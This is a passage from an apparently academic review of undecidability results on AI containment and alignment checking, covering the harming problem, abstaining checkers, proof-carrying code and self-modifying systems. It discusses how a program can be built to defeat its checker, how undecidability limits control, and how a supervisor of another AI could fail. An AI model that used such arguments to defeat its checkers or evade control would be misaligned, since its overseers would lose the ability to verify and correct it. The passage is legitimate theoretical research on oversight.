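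The proof that the harming problem is undecidable takes any Turing machine T and input I, and defines a program that runs T on I and then harms humans. T by itself can't hurt anyone because it has no contact with the outside world. The program therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a solution to the harming problem would also solve the halting problem.

To extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and so run any program, and that its language must contain an operation that harms humans. They reject restricting AI to programs that people can verify. Verification works for train scheduling, they write, but is too restrictive for machines that help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. In practice, they expect approximate containment at best, with an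 error rate that may be tiny but is never zero.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputed the extra premise after the article drew wide press coverage. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) first distinguishes arbitrary programs from particular ones, using the example that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. It argues that an AI "could be in principle engineered to not execute arbitrary subroutines". Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people don't carry out programs at random, and that designers can make software more predictable than people. It concedes that a program can be predictable in principle and still too complex to predict in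 practice.

The second argument is necessary because the first doesn't settle the matter. A program that runs any code it receives, including harmful operations, is one particular program, yet no checker can tell for every input whether that program will do harm. A designer has to avoid building such a program.

Melo and colleagues agree with CSER here, although they don't cite its response. They mention Alfonseca and colleagues' construction as similar to their own, but conclude that developers can still build provably aligned AI. Their halting requirement also conflicts with the extra premise. A machine that always halts can't simulate a universal machine, because simulating a program that runs forever takes forever.

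Guaranteed halting helps more with the harming problem than with the problem Melo and colleagues study. The harming problem is about a single run. If R always halts, a checker that has a copy of D and can recognize harm can run R on D in isolation and look at what R tries to do. Melo and colleagues need a verdict that covers every possible input, and the program that runs M for t steps shows that halting alone doesn't make that decidable.

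The theorem also depends on how exact the control has to be. Alfonseca and colleagues require the controller to allow every harmless run. A controller could instead try each run in isolation and block any that fails a test for harm or hasn't finished after a million steps. It would block some harmless runs, but if the test is reliable, it would never let a harmful one through.

### Competing agents

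Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also start from universality. They assume that an AI approaching general intelligence must be expressive enough for the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to apply to it. (Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from them.) They infer that such an AI will behave unpredictably and that nobody can force it to be aligned.

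They advise developers to make use of misalignment. Many agents with different and partly overlapping goals would compete, and those closest to human interests would help keep any single agent from dominating. No central program would direct them, since such a program would be another agent that nobody could fully control.

Undecidability alone does not show that alignment is unattainable. A class of programs can lack a general test for alignment and still contain aligned programs, such as one that always prints "OK". Melo and colleagues want to build such systems. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues would need to show that no generally intelligent system can be aligned, which is the premise that CSER disputes.

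Whether a group of competing agents ever does harm is also undecidable in general, because one program can simulate the whole group. Diversity among the agents might still reduce the risk, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues claim only that it offers "some degree of soft controllability".

Their experiments provide little evidence about that. They staged ethical debates on ten topics and analyzed 1,029 comments. In one setup, a human expert on AI ethics provoked proprietary models. In the other, two open models prompted to be contrarian provoked other open models. The open models changed their opinions more often and took a greater number of distinct positions. But the provocateurs also differed, so the models themselves may not explain the whole difference. The debates also didn't measure whether disagreement between agents prevents harm.

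### Checkers that may abstain

A checker that has to classify every program correctly can't exist, but one that sometimes answers "don't know" can. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no such system can be accurate, be trusted, and have human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain, and trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving any case whose answer a person can prove.

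Their main proof is about whether programs halt, and they extend it to harmful behavior. It resembles the argument about program C. Suppose C asks a checker A, which always halts but may abstain, whether C is aligned. C replies DELETE if A answers "aligned" and OK otherwise. If A is accurate, it can't answer "aligned", because C would then reply DELETE. So C always replies OK and is aligned. Anyone who trusts A can conclude this, but A has to abstain.

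People have the advantage here because they assume that A is accurate, and a second checker built on the same assumption could certify C too. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that a new version of C that calls the improved checker defeats it in the same way.

A time limit doesn't close the gap. For any number of steps T, they construct a program with a short proof that it won't halt within T steps, but an accurate checker needs almost T steps to reach that answer. Letting the checker give rough probabilities doesn't close the gap either. A checker that always halts and whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones still abstains on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

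Panigrahy and Sharan offer little practical advice. They describe these as worst cases and say that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases, and that weaker definitions may be good enough for many applications. Melo and colleagues lose little, because C is designed only to defeat its checker, and a developer who assembles systems from proven parts has no reason to build it.

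In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that if alignment has to hold for all inputs, a check can have any two of three properties, but not all three: soundness, completeness and tractability. A sound check never passes a misaligned system, a complete check passes every aligned one, and a tractable check has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. For networks that can simulate any Turing machine, this limit follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly in that group because their context and numerical precision are limited. For them, the obstacle is that checking even feed-forward networks is NP-hard.

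Agarwal's second argument is that finitely many tests can't establish a property of infinitely many inputs. The example is a classifier that outputs 1 when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers unless a test falls between those values. This limits a verifier that sees only the classifier's outputs. A verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05, and the verifier in Melo and colleagues' theorem does read the code. Agarwal's first argument is still enough to establish the conflict between the three properties.

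Agarwal also trained a small network that was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast, sound method certified areas covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for larger areas. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may output less than 0.5 somewhere in the region, in which case the method was correct not to certify the whole region.

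Agarwal advises that every safety claim should state which of the three properties it gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what it doesn't. By this standard, Melo and colleagues give up completeness, because an aligned system built without their proven operations gets no certificate.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that checking safety is coNP-complete, which also makes a fast general method unlikely. Yao concludes that developers must limit what AI can do, accept some risk they can't rule out, or find methods that don't rely on verification. Building only systems that one can prove safe is a version of the first option, and how much capability developers would have to give up is an open question. Großmann, who also holds that alignment is not solvable in general, acknowledges that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

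### Programs that come with proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would require the builder to supply the proof. They propose wide use of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Hardware would check the proofs and run only programs with valid ones. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking it is simple. They mention a 300-line checker for the proof language Metamath. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the code and the proof, as long as it doesn't write the checker. People would still specify what the code must do, with help from AI.

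Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proof checking, because the checker only has to decide whether a given proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro report that AI could already find many proofs by itself in 2022, when a system from Meta proved 82.6% of Metamath theorems. But proving that a system is safe also requires specifying what counts as safe.

Melo and colleagues write that their argument reinforces Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal and that a halting requirement could strengthen it. The two programs differ more than Melo and colleagues suggest. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, then AI tools would extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. Melo and colleagues object to relying only on interpreting models after training, and they want network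 architectures that have the guarantees from the start.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to safe control. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. For a finite computer this is correct in principle, because checking every state would either prove the property or reveal a violation. But such a proof may be far too long for anyone to write down, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever manage to prove it.

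*On Controllability of AI* (2020) takes the opposite view, that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof about a real-world AI might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. That is a serious problem for a proof that a robot will never injure anyone. A proof that a program never replies DELETE assumes much less, mainly that the hardware runs the program correctly.

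### The published response

Few authors have discussed Melo and colleagues' paper. Agarwal works on closely related questions without citing it, as do Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues. Others have cited it only for the claim that no algorithm can guarantee safe behavior, without mentioning its proposal to build from proven parts. The only detailed response appears to be a 2026 preprint by Gumbau Mezquita, which makes three objections.

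The first is about finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a program can check one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, but argues that an AI needs a guarantee across all finite hardware configurations, which is undecidable. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as ten computers and the links between them. A sentence of first-order logic, such as "every computer has a link to another computer", can be true in some structures and false in others. A program can check a sentence in any one finite structure by going through its objects, but the theorem shows that no program can determine for every sentence whether it is true in all finite structures.

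The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence describing a complete run of M that ends in a halting state, with a grid recording the contents of each tape square at each step. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts.

This doesn't refute Melo and colleagues, who need a guarantee for the system they build. The objection applies only if the guarantee has to cover every configuration. Even then, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for all sentences, but it doesn't rule out proving a particular one. For example, the same short proof shows that the output filter never passes on DELETE on a computer of any size, so it covers infinitely many configurations.

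Gumbau Mezquita takes Melo and colleagues to mean machines that halt and have a finite range of inputs. A more direct objection to the paper would have been that, without a finite range of inputs, alignment can be undecidable even for a single class of always-halting programs, without considering different hardware.

The second objection is that checking even one finite system can be intractable. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the problem can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. A finite problem can be too large to search, as in chess, which has about 10^44 positions by Gumbau Mezquita's figure. Melo and colleagues already accept that checking may be intractable. Intractability is a good reason to doubt exhaustive checking, but it matters less for a system whose builders supply a proof as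 they build it.

The third objection concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a program that takes the code of one version and returns the code of the next. For a broad class of such programs, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the new version has the same safety status as the old one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving safety status. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that, even when the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe.

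That conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof relies on cases in which the current version may be unsafe. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so the outcome is predictable.

The conclusion is still right for other kinds of modification. Suppose a system replies OK to every message and stores the code of some machine M without running it. Its next version is the earlier program that runs M for t steps and replies DELETE if M has halted. The current version is aligned, but the next one is aligned only if M never halts. Both versions always halt, so requiring machines to halt doesn't help here.

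A developer can avoid having to decide every case by letting the system change only when it supplies a proof that the new version is aligned. If the first version is aligned and the checker accepts only valid proofs, every later version is aligned too. However, the system must forgo some safe changes. If M never halts but nobody can prove it, the checker rejects the update above even though it is harmless. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the undecidability result may not apply when a system can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes, and that a system that must prove its actions safe will have to pass up some safe ones.

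Gumbau Mezquita still maintains that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing. But a system could answer every message with 1 in its first version, 2 in its second, and so on. Its behavior would never stop changing, yet a one-line proof shows that no version would ever reply DELETE. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that such a system isn't general, since the preprint defines general AI as modifying itself without restriction. In that case, the result doesn't apply to Melo and colleagues' proposal, which restricts a system to operations that preserve alignment.

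The preprint also argues against having one AI supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita reasons that a supervisor must itself be a general AI to judge everything a general AI might do, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This regress is a problem for a supervisor that has to work out by itself whether the other system is safe. A proof checker only has to check the proofs it is given, so it can stay small and never change, even when the system that writes the proofs is far more complex.
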